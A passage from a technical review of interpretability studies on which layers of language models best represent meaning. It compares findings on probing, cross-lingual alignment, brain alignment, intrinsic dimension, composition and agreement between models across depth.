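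Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *Reading Between the Layers* that pooling can change which layer is best. They tested 25 models on 13 datasets. When they averaged tokens, the best layer came early in 61.1% of runs. When they used the vector of CLS, a special token that represents the whole text in models like BERT, it came late in 66.8%. They conclude that "no fixed depth rule transfers". Among models that read in both directions, the final layer was still best in 23.5% of comparisons. The study provides weaker evidence about left-to-right models because the main experiments included only four, the largest with about half a billion parameters, and tested them only on multiple-choice questions, where the final layer was already competitive.

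The prompt can also change which layer is best. *ReverseEOL* (2026) studies embedding methods that prompt a model to condense a sentence into one word and then take the last token's vector. On sentence-similarity tasks in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the final layer was never the best, but the next-to-last layer was the best or very close to it. This is probably because the prompt makes the model prepare to output the sentence's meaning, so late layers continue to represent it.

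### Properties of single words

In tests on single words, the best layers are earlier than in many tests on whole texts. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words, including how often a word occurs, how pleasant people find it, and how concrete it is. Most of the values come from human ratings or experiments. The researchers tested ten models, including Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and five smaller models that process text in both directions.

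A probe can appear successful without finding the property it is meant to measure. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore trained a second set of probes on shuffled values and subtracted their scores from those of the real probes. They call the difference selectivity. To summarise where a property is easiest to read, they calculated a centre of mass:

COM = Σ (l/L) s(l) / Σ s(l)

Here l is the layer, L is the number of layers, and s(l) is the selectivity at that layer minus the lowest selectivity at any layer.

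Word frequency peaked early, while emotional tone, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. This order was broadly similar across models. When the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models exceeded 0.30, and it reached above 0.70 between models of the same type. The order is more informative than the exact positions, because a property that is equally easy to read at almost every layer also has a centre of mass near 50%.

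Selectivity was never highest in the final layer. In the left-to-right models, the last fifth of the layers contained only 0.86% of the best results, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found late peaks for whole texts. The two findings are compatible if later layers increasingly use a token's vector to represent the text around it. Rizwan and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that Gemma's later layers recovered from the mid-depth dip but were no better than its early layers at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

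The location of these peaks also depends on the method. Words presented alone gave sharper and later peaks than words in sentences. With sentences, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum through much of the network, so using a layer other than the best one would often reduce selectivity only slightly. For the models that read in both directions, the last fifth of layers contained 7.41% of the best results when measured by selectivity, but 29.66% when measured by the probes' uncorrected scores.

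### Meaning shared across languages

A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few words, so translations are a useful test of whether a layer represents meaning. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whether they are in English, Chinese or computer code. They tested this with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only in the middle layers were the representations of translations clearly more similar than those of unrelated sentences. This was also true of BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant training language.

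Wu and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's vector to find the token closest to that vector. When Llama-3 was given Chinese text, its vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32 (53% to 97% depth) were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. The representation they describe as intermediate therefore extends almost to the output. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese text, English input instead produced vectors closer to Chinese tokens.

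To test whether the models use this shared space, Wu and colleagues changed vectors in it and observed the output. Their results for sentiment are weak. Adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" raised the average sentiment of Llama-3's Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159, an increase smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds (0.026). The effect was much larger in a test on code. The Python function "range" can take just an end value, or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17 of Llama-2 changed up to 67% of 159 one-value calls into two-value calls.

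Several other studies also find the strongest agreement between languages near the middle. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) measured how well a sentence's vector retrieves its translation in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Average accuracy across 35 languages and 1,190 language directions was highest at the middle layer. When they trained the models to bring translations closer together there, skills learned in one language transferred better to others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that mutual k-NN between English and four other languages peaks in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. The peak does not seem to require English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and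 Chinese shared the most features across languages in layers 5 and 6. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that separately trained single-language models matched translations best at layers 6 to 8 of 12.

The tokenizer can shift this region. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained otherwise similar models with tokenizers built for different numbers of languages. Agreement between languages rose towards the later layers and fell only at the last one. In these models, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15, English and German first reached a high level of agreement at layer 13 (about 88% depth) with a tokenizer built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 (about 69% depth) with a tokenizer built for two.

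Similarity does not peak in the middle layers for every kind of content. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare how different languages arrange their colour words. Average scores fell from 0.61 to 0.71 at the start of the models to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the final layers. Colour words need little context, which may be why the early layers already arrange them similarly.

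Information about a problem's difficulty also becomes more specific to each language in deeper layers. According to *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, this makes probes more accurate within a language but worse at transferring to others.

### Similarity to brain activity

Neuroscientists have compared layers with brain activity recorded while people read or listened to language. They usually fit a linear map from a layer's vectors to the activity that the same text produced, then measure how well the map predicts new recordings. This provides a standard that does not depend on benchmark labels, though it does not test whether a layer is useful for a task.

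*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI and found that intermediate layers generally matched brain activity best, though the exact depth varied. In one of the studies, the match peaked in relatively early layers of LLaMA models and then declined slowly, while in OPT models it peaked about three quarters of the way through. That study suggests that LLaMA's larger training set might explain the difference. Because the datasets, brain regions and methods differ so much, the review recommends treating the effects of depth as qualitative patterns.

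More recent results are mixed. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) finds an intermediate peak in Llama-3.1 both when people speak and when they listen. Its main brain map uses layer 13, which was chosen because earlier studies had found intermediate peaks. During listening, however, the match in the part of the cortex that first processes sound tended to rise again in the last tenth of the model. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports lower scores in the middle of multilingual BERT's 12 layers than at either end. The scores were all low, with a maximum of 0.038, so small differences between layers may not mean much. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* links the layers that best match brain activity to a high intrinsic dimension,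 the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary.

### What "middle" covers

Studies that support "middle" or "intermediate" layers often use these terms for different parts of a model. The percentages below come from the studies or are calculated from the layer numbers they report.

| Study | What it measured | Where results were best |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | 32 English text tasks | Often around the middle, but any layer before the last counts as intermediate |
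| Rizwan and colleagues | English text tasks | The last few layers, with a valley at 40–60% |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Multilingual classification, read just before the MLP | 50–70% |
| *LLM-based Embeddings* | 14 text tasks, using attention vectors | 50–85% |
| *ReverseEOL* | Sentence similarity with a special prompt | About 97% |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | Properties of single words | Varies by property, but almost never the last 20% in left-to-right models |
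| *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* | Matching translations between separate models | 50–67% |
| *Alignment without Transfer* | Agreement between English and German | High from 69–88% onward, depending on the tokenizer |
| López-Cardona and colleagues | Match with brain activity | Relatively early in LLaMA, about 75% in OPT |

For the meaning of whole texts, most of these ranges begin at 50% depth or later. A comparison layer at exactly 50% is therefore at the shallow edge of the region the evidence supports, and Rizwan and colleagues' results would place it in a valley. In a model with 32 layers, the range from 50% to 85% runs from layer 16 to layer 27. When comparing how two models represent whole texts using only one layer from each, the case for 60% or 70% depth is somewhat better than the case for the midpoint.

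## Whether middle layers are where meanings are combined

The usual argument for the middle layers includes the claim that the model builds the meaning of a phrase or sentence there from its parts and their arrangement. This process, called composition, gives "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" different meanings, although both contain the same words. The claim is stronger than saying that the middle layers are useful for sorting or searching texts, because a layer can be useful for those tasks even if the model works out what the texts mean elsewhere.

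The idea that middle layers combine meanings involves three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that combined meanings can be read from the middle layers. Researchers can test this with a probe, if it can't succeed just by recognising a single word. A stronger claim is that the middle layers do the combining. Probing the residual stream cannot show this, because the stream is a running sum that also contains what earlier layers added. Researchers have to examine what each layer adds, or alter a layer and see whether the model still combines the parts. The strongest claim is that the combining is concentrated in the middle layers. To test this, researchers have to repeat the same test at every depth and check that the measure does not change with depth for some unrelated reason.

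Someone choosing an anchor layer mainly needs composed meaning to be readable there in both models. Where the models compute that meaning still matters, because if the anchor is too early, one of them will have only partly computed it.

### A rise in intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for a change across layers in how representations vary from text to text. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They took 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile, kept the last token's vector at each layer, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's cloud of points.

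The estimate relies on how quickly distances grow as one moves to more remote neighbours. In a space with d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. Reaching twice as many neighbours therefore means going about 2^(1/d) times as far, which is 2 times as far in one dimension, 1.41 times in two and only 1.07 times in ten. For each text i, Cheng and colleagues calculated

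μᵢ = (distance to neighbour number 2k) / (distance to neighbour number k)

and found the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With k = 1 and n texts, the solution is

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

The result depends on k because noise affects very short distances and the curvature of the cloud affects long ones. The researchers tried a range of values and chose by eye one where the estimate was stable.

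Intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below 4,096, but it rose and fell with depth. In four of the models, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 (about 20% to 63% depth). In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23 (53% to 72%). Layer 16, the midpoint, is inside this phase in four models and just before it in OPT, so comparing Llama with OPT at 50% depth would compare different stages. All five models also had a second peak near the end, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

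The peak in dimension depends on what the model has learned about language. Shuffling the tokens before cutting the passages kept the dimension low at every layer. An untrained model had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared layers using a measure called information imbalance. For each text, it takes the nearest neighbour in space A and looks up that neighbour's rank in space B:

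Δ(A → B) = (2/n) × the average rank in B of each text's nearest neighbour in A

A Δ value near 0 means that A's neighbours are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that closeness in A does not predict closeness in B. Δ was high from the peak layers to the first layer, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had not been neighbours in the input.

Probes' ability to recover a sentence's length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak, and their ability to detect particular words also dropped. In three other tests, probes had to detect swapped words, an out-of-place word, or two clauses in the wrong order. Their accuracy on these tests was generally at or near its maximum within the peak, as was the accuracy of classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments.

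After that, accuracy on most of these tests stayed roughly level through the remaining layers. The results therefore suggest a depth at which abstract information first becomes readable, but give little reason to prefer middle layers to later ones. One exception is that particular words became easier to detect again after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a word, so a late layer may reflect wording more than a middle one does.

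### Agreement at the peak and earlier peaks in better models

Cheng and colleagues also used information imbalance to compare models. Where the high-dimensional phases of two models overlapped, the nearest neighbours in one model tended to be close in the other. This is a loose standard of closeness, because they counted an information imbalance (Δ) of up to 0.1 as low. With 10,000 texts, a Δ of 0.1 means that one model's nearest neighbour is on average about the 500th nearest in the other. Low values also occurred outside the overlap, so they suggested that high dimension may be sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

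The agreement was often one-sided. Pythia and OPT had the highest dimensions, and their neighbours predicted those of the other models better than the other models' neighbours predicted theirs. CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN are symmetric, so they would not detect this asymmetry. When the researchers tried other measures, CKA gave broadly similar patterns, but RSA and a measure of shared neighbours gave no interpretable result.

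The peak began earlier in models that predicted text better. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) between the layer where the peak began and surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns the actual next token a lower probability. The height of the peak was more weakly related to surprisal, with a correlation of −0.46 (p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 points, but these come from only five models, each measured on three collections, and OPT's unusually late peak could account for much of the first correlation. If the pattern holds more widely, a layer at a fixed percentage of the model's depth would tend to fall later in the phase for a better model than for a worse one.

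These experiments do not show that high dimension is part of how a model composes meaning. Cheng and colleagues leave the causal question to future work and suggest testing it by removing layers or constraining their dimension.

### Sentence structures that separate at different depths

Ordinary text varies in too many ways to show which kind of processing raises the dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. The study first found the peak again on ordinary text, in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three not in the earlier study. It then compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions in which "that" replaces "and", which puts the second clause inside the first.

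The two sets had similar intrinsic dimension in early layers. The curves then separated, usually at or just before the peak for ordinary text but considerably earlier in Qwen, and the nested sentences had the higher dimension from there on. Vocabulary can't explain the difference, so this is some of the better evidence that models register structure at these depths.

The pattern was different for other sentence structures. In "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", a clause separates the subject from its verb, which people find harder than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences had the higher dimension only until about the peak. The two curves then merged, and in four of the six models their order reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the order reversed because they used the representation of the last token, and the easier sentence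 ends inside a nested clause. Sentences with an ambiguous clause had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones, with no clear change at the peak.

The depth at which structure becomes visible therefore depends on the kind of structure and on which token the researcher reads. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) report that the intrinsic dimension of a dataset's representations reflects how compositional the dataset is. They attribute this relationship to linguistic features that the model learns in training. Their finding supports using intrinsic dimension as a sign of compositional content, but not for locating the layer where composition happens.

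### Adjectives and nouns

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used three tasks to test a small, well-defined case of composition. In AddOne, the model must judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence without its adjective. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. In PLANE, it must judge whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced by a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. CompComb uses the similarity between vectors to check whether a model distinguishes a trenchcoat, which is a coat, from a turncoat, which is not.

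They used three versions each of Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2, and trained linear probes for the first two tasks on every fifth layer. The probes performed above chance throughout, and their accuracy typically peaked in intermediate layers. In a 32-layer model, the probed layers are about 16 percentage points of depth apart, which is too coarse to distinguish a peak at 50% depth from one at 60%.

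A probe might also succeed by recognising the adjective, without detecting how it combines with the noun. "Alleged" nearly always cancels the implication that the noun applies, and whether an adjective carries over in PLANE depends largely on the adjective. The comparison with a random baseline does not rule this out. Testing the probe on adjectives absent from its training data would be more informative.

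The models' own answers followed a different pattern from the probe results. On AddOne, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 77.97 out of 100 in its base version and 18.01 after instruction tuning, while the probe results stayed fairly stable across versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that probing shows the information is present but not whether the model uses it. The information may also have little effect on distances between texts. A paraphrase test by Rizwan and colleagues suggests this, since models often failed when only an attribute or relation changed. A similarity score at a middle layer could therefore miss composed meaning that a probe can find.

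### Attention heads that combine information

Each layer's attention consists of several parts called heads, which work in parallel. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the heads that combine information rather than pass it on. Their main example was Qwen3-8B.

The researchers had the models solve ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths questions, and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they measured how well the two lengths at one step predict the two lengths at the next. They then split this predictive information into parts, including one that is available only from both heads together at both steps, and another that is available from either head alone at both steps. A head's score is the first part minus the second, averaged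 over its pairings with all other heads. They call high-scoring heads composition-oriented and low-scoring heads preservation-oriented.

The word "composition" may mislead, because two heads could have a high score without combining the meanings of any words. The score uses only the length of each output and ignores its direction, which carries most of the information about content.

When Zhang, Shen and colleagues disabled heads in Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell most if they started with the composition-oriented heads, less if they chose heads at random, and least if they started with the preservation-oriented ones. This makes the score more credible because it shows that the score identifies heads that matter for solving these problems, though they could matter for reasons other than composition.

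In Qwen3-8B, the composition-oriented heads were concentrated in the middle layers. They appeared somewhat earlier in Qwen3-4B and across a wider range of layers in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, composition-oriented and preservation-oriented heads alternated more across the intermediate layers and did not form one continuous block. Gemma's pattern was broad and noisy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues see the rarity of such heads in the outermost layers as the common feature. This supports avoiding the first and last layers when comparing models, but it doesn't show which depth in Qwen corresponds to which in Llama.

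Another of their experiments comes closer to testing where a model computes something. They wrote sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA in two sets of words with none in common, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". For each layer, they trained a probe on what the layer adds to the residual stream:

Δ(l) = x(l) − x(l − 1)

where x(l) is the vector after layer l. The probe learned to identify the pattern in one set of words, and the researchers tested it on the other. Accuracy was highest for the additions made by middle layers, where probes for the identity of the last visible word did worse. Recognising a pattern requires comparing positions, so a single word can't reveal it, and using Δ(l) excludes most of what earlier layers had already written. The result is fairly direct evidence that middle layers write abstract relational information. The material is very simple,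 however, with six patterns and 20 sequences for each pattern in each set of words.

In the same study, intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had found. The two studies used different methods to estimate dimension and, more importantly, applied them to different kinds of vectors. Cheng and colleagues used one vector from each of thousands of unrelated passages, whereas Zhang, Shen and colleagues used vectors from successive steps in the solutions to 50 maths problems, which have much more in common. Skean and colleagues' prompt entropy differs from both measures because it concerns the tokens within one text. A model could bring the tokens of each text closer together while making different texts vary in more ways. Neither high nor low dimension is therefore a reliable sign of composition unless the inputs are the same.

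### Smaller contributions after the midpoint

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer changes the residual stream. Their main example was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. The relative contribution of layer l is

‖x(l) − x(l − 1)‖ / ‖x(l − 1)‖

It was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention, the part that moves information between tokens.

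Some decline is expected because the residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, so an addition of constant length becomes a smaller share of the total. This would explain a gradual decline but not the sharp drop halfway through. The direction of the additions also changed at about the same point. In the later part of the first half, layers mostly added vectors that pointed against the existing stream, partly erasing it. After the midpoint, they mostly reinforced it.

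The researchers then tested whether each layer's output was useful to later tokens. They skipped the layer only up to a certain point in the text and looked at the computation after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. But when they skipped a layer for every token, late layers mattered as much for the model's predictions as early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token, using information already in the stream.

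If so, most of the combining happens before the midpoint. A middle layer would still be a sensible place to read the combined meaning, because the running sum carries it forward from earlier layers.

Qwen3-32B was an exception to this pattern. It used all of its layers, and began to integrate information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, or 63% depth. A researcher reading the stream at the model's midpoint would see it before much of the integration had started.

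The estimated end of the productive phase also depends on how it is measured. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) examined Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning. One of their measures finds the layer where additions stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. That layer was usually between 56% and 75% of the way through the model, and model size made little difference. Another measure finds the layer where the logit lens begins to give roughly the model's final answers. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on one set of questions, the first measure gave 64% and the second 96%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly those based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

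### Problems that need more steps

In a simple account of composition, early layers process words, the next layers combine them into phrases, and later layers combine phrases into larger meanings. Problems with several steps can test this account. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model that works in stages must identify France before it can look up Paris. Within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first. Questions with four steps should therefore need more layers than questions with two.

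Csordás and colleagues looked for this in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with a known number of steps, and in MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. They used 20 examples at each level. For every layer l, they measured the effect e(l) that skipping it had on later computation, and calculated a depth score:

depth score = Σ l e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score stayed about the same across difficulty levels and numbers of steps, whereas it would have risen if harder problems relied more on later layers. In a separate test on arithmetic, the researchers erased one token's vector at a given layer by replacing it with an average vector. All the tokens in the problem stayed important until about the middle of the model, and the model did not keep using the numbers for later steps for more layers than those for earlier steps.

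The models seem to apply a similar amount of processing to every problem, which counts against the idea that layers build meaning in stages, with the middle layers combining parts into wholes. If they worked that way, a problem with more parts should extend the combining stage or push it deeper. The finding does not rule out simpler composition, because joining an adjective to a noun may take only a layer or two, well within the first half. Models can also still solve problems in stages by writing down intermediate results, since each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

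That possibility also weakens the test, because the depth score averages over positions in an answer. If the answer spells out its steps, each token may need only a little computation, however hard the whole problem is. Hu and colleagues also averaged over answer tokens and found no consistent increase in depth from everyday language questions to high-school maths contests.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by requiring a single-token answer. Each story lists family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model must complete with "daughter". The researchers tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on stories with 2 to 10 relations to combine.

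Under the logit lens, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through every model, with some variation between model families. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly on the task at every length.

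They also used causal patching to trace where the model combines information. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed too. They then reran the changed story, but replaced the vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the original story. If restoring the relation word's vector brings back the original answer, the information about that relation is still at that word, or the final token has yet to collect it. If restoring the final token's vector brings back the original answer, the final token has already received the information. The model moves and combines the information in the layers between these two stages.

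In longer stories, information generally left the relation word at an earlier layer. The models thus appear to spread the work over more layers when there is more to combine, both by starting sooner and by continuing deeper. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited, but it was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they trained on the task. When training could change every part of the model, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, but the model lost its general language ability. Csordás and colleagues also saw deeper steps of a calculation use more layers in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. The architecture evidently allows models to combine meanings in stages, even if ordinary training on text does little to encourage it.

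Some failures are consistent with meanings being combined over several layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two-step questions for which a model had learned each fact separately. When the second step differed from the training distribution, lower layers still correctly represented the intermediate entity, such as France in the example above. Upper layers failed to use it because they had mainly learned to turn such representations into outputs, not to reason further with them. A comparison at one middle layer could therefore find that two models represent the intermediate entity in the same way, even if only one of them answers the question correctly.

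*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested the effect of removing layers and found that shallow layers matter most for predicting text and retrieving information, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Csordás and colleagues, who also found late layers important for the current prediction. It does mean that a layer can contribute little to later tokens and still be necessary for reasoning.

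### Trends that come from the remaining depth

Many of these experiments change something at one layer and observe the effect later in the model. The result depends on which layer is changed and how many layers follow it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) separated these two influences in studying how SAE features combine.

By compositionality they mean something narrower than the composition of meanings. They ask whether the joint effect of several features on a model's behaviour equals the sum of their individual effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at a layer, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. Their main measure is

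SAR₁ = variance that the best sum of individual effects leaves unexplained / total variance

Suppose there are only two features, and the model's score for the right answer is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone, and 4 with both. The best additive predictions are −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, each off by 0.5. The errors have a variance of 0.25 and the scores have a variance of 2.25, so SAR₁ is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. If the score with both features had been 2, SAR₁ would be 0.

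Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on three tasks: copying, recalling facts, and working out which person in a sentence receives something. SAR₁ was lower in the late layer in eight of the nine comparisons. This could mean that features interact in earlier layers and that the model has finished combining them by the later ones.

To check, the researchers replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same directions and had the same total. The SAE did not learn these mixtures as features, and there is no reason to expect the model to treat them as units. Their SAR₁ also fell in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend must come from the model's remaining layers. Features interact when later computation responds to them nonlinearly, and less computation remains after a late layer.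 Ma and colleagues prove that if the remaining computation were exactly linear apart from a constant, SAR₁ would be 0 for any choice of directions.

The learned features still had a lower SAR₁ than the random mixtures in all 33 combinations of model, task and layer, so the SAEs had found directions whose effects are easier to add up. This comparison at a fixed layer is much better evidence about the features than the change from early to late layers.

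The experiments that skip layers face a similar problem. Skipping layer 5 of an 80-layer model leaves 75 layers in which the disturbance can grow, while skipping layer 60 leaves only 20. This may explain some of the decline that Csordás and colleagues found in the influence of later layers, but it would not readily explain an abrupt change near the middle. In one of their tests, Zhang, Shen and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputing only that layer, so the disturbance could not build up. Contributions from middle layers still mattered more than those from the outer layers. A control like the random mixtures would make such results easier to interpret. Researchers could, for example, add a random vector of the same magnitude as the layer's output at each depth and check whether its effect declines in the same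 way.

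## Whether different models agree most in their middle layers

Two models can both have useful information at a layer but represent it differently. At 60% depth, for example, both might separate paraphrases from other sentences but arrange the sentences so differently that RSA or mutual k-NN gives a low score. Models can also agree for uninteresting reasons, as they do at the embedding layer. Evidence that middle layers are informative therefore doesn't show which layers agree most across models.

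Researchers who measured agreement between models at several depths report conflicting results. Some found the most agreement in the middle layers, while others found the least there. Wolfram and Schein compared layers at matched depths and found that agreement varied fairly little with depth.

### Overlap between SAE features

Some of the evidence for a peak in the middle comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same web text through two models and recorded how strongly each SAE feature responded to each token. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose responses correlated with it most. They dropped duplicates, pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs with no top word in common, then compared how the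 directions of the remaining features are arranged in each model. Because this method compares features rather than texts, a high score means that features that respond to similar tokens are arranged similarly in both models.

Their main measure was SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). It reduces each model's table of feature directions to the few dimensions along which the features spread out most. It then looks for a weighted sum of the first table's columns and one of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for further independent sums, and averages the m correlations:

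SVCCA = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ

SVCCA ignores uneven stretching among the dimensions it keeps, whereas RSA is sensitive to it.

Lan and colleagues found the highest similarity scores between the middle layers of different models. In the two smallest Pythia models, layers 1 to 3 of the 6-layer model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 12-layer model. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, both about halfway through their models, had a similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features.

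*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) examined the two Gemma 2 models more closely. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one (58% and 48% depth, since these SAEs number layers from zero). Other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, early layers about 0.35, and the larger model's layer 39, near its end, about 0.37. RSA scores followed the same pattern but were much lower, peaking at 0.22 and staying below 0.08 at the edges.

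The correlation between paired features' responses averaged 0.60 across the middle layers but peaked at 0.70 between layer 22 of one model and layer 39 of the other, at 88% and 95% depth. Features near the end of the two models thus respond most similarly to the same tokens, while features near the middle have the most similar arrangement. These results do not necessarily favor the middle layers for testing whether two models detect the same things in a text.

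The scores also describe only part of each layer. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs, partly because the features in them shared top words. A high score means that the kept features are arranged alike, but a layer could get one with few matched features. SVCCA scores also tend to rise as the number of features falls. In one of their tests, random pairings scored 0.05 with 228 features about time but 0.15 with 24 features about emotions, so comparing layers that kept different numbers of features requires care.

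### Translations, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) is also cited as evidence for a peak in the middle layers, but most of its experiments compare languages within one model. The researchers gave the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 sentences from novels and their translations. To measure agreement, they used information imbalance, as Cheng and colleagues did. Lower values mean better agreement.

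Representations of English and Italian text predicted each other best in the central layers. The pattern across layers was almost the same for Spanish, Dutch, German and French, and similar but weaker for Hungarian. Averaging over many tokens gave considerably better agreement than using only the last token. The stronger agreement in the central layers supports the idea that middle layers represent meaning in a way that depends little on language, but each model could do this differently.

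Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B at equal relative depths, using the same English text for both. Information imbalance was very low in the first layers, probably because the word embeddings are similar, and rose to a small peak at about 10% depth. It then fell to its lowest level and stayed there until roughly the midpoint, with each model's representations predicting the other's equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama's neighbours far better than the reverse.

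An anchor at 50% depth would be at the late edge of the region where these two models agree in both directions, whereas for text tasks 50% is at the early edge of the best range. A symmetric measure would also not show that one model still predicts the other fairly well in the later layers. The result covers only one pair of models, one of which is more than 80 times larger than the other.

### Five small models with the least agreement in the middle

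In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They compared five models from different developers: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts in ten categories, including questions, facts, emotional sentences and deliberate nonsense. The main comparison used only 160 texts from each set, leaving out code and non-English text because every model places them far from everything else.

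They averaged each text's token vectors and compared the models using RSA with cosine distances. Across the ten pairs of models, average agreement at the embedding layer was 0.90 on one set of texts and 0.93 on the other. It was lowest at 25% depth, stayed between 0.33 and 0.45 through the middle layers, and rose to 0.64 and 0.65 at the final layer. Shuffling the texts gave scores centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so the models clearly agree in the middle layers, though less than at the embedding and final layers.

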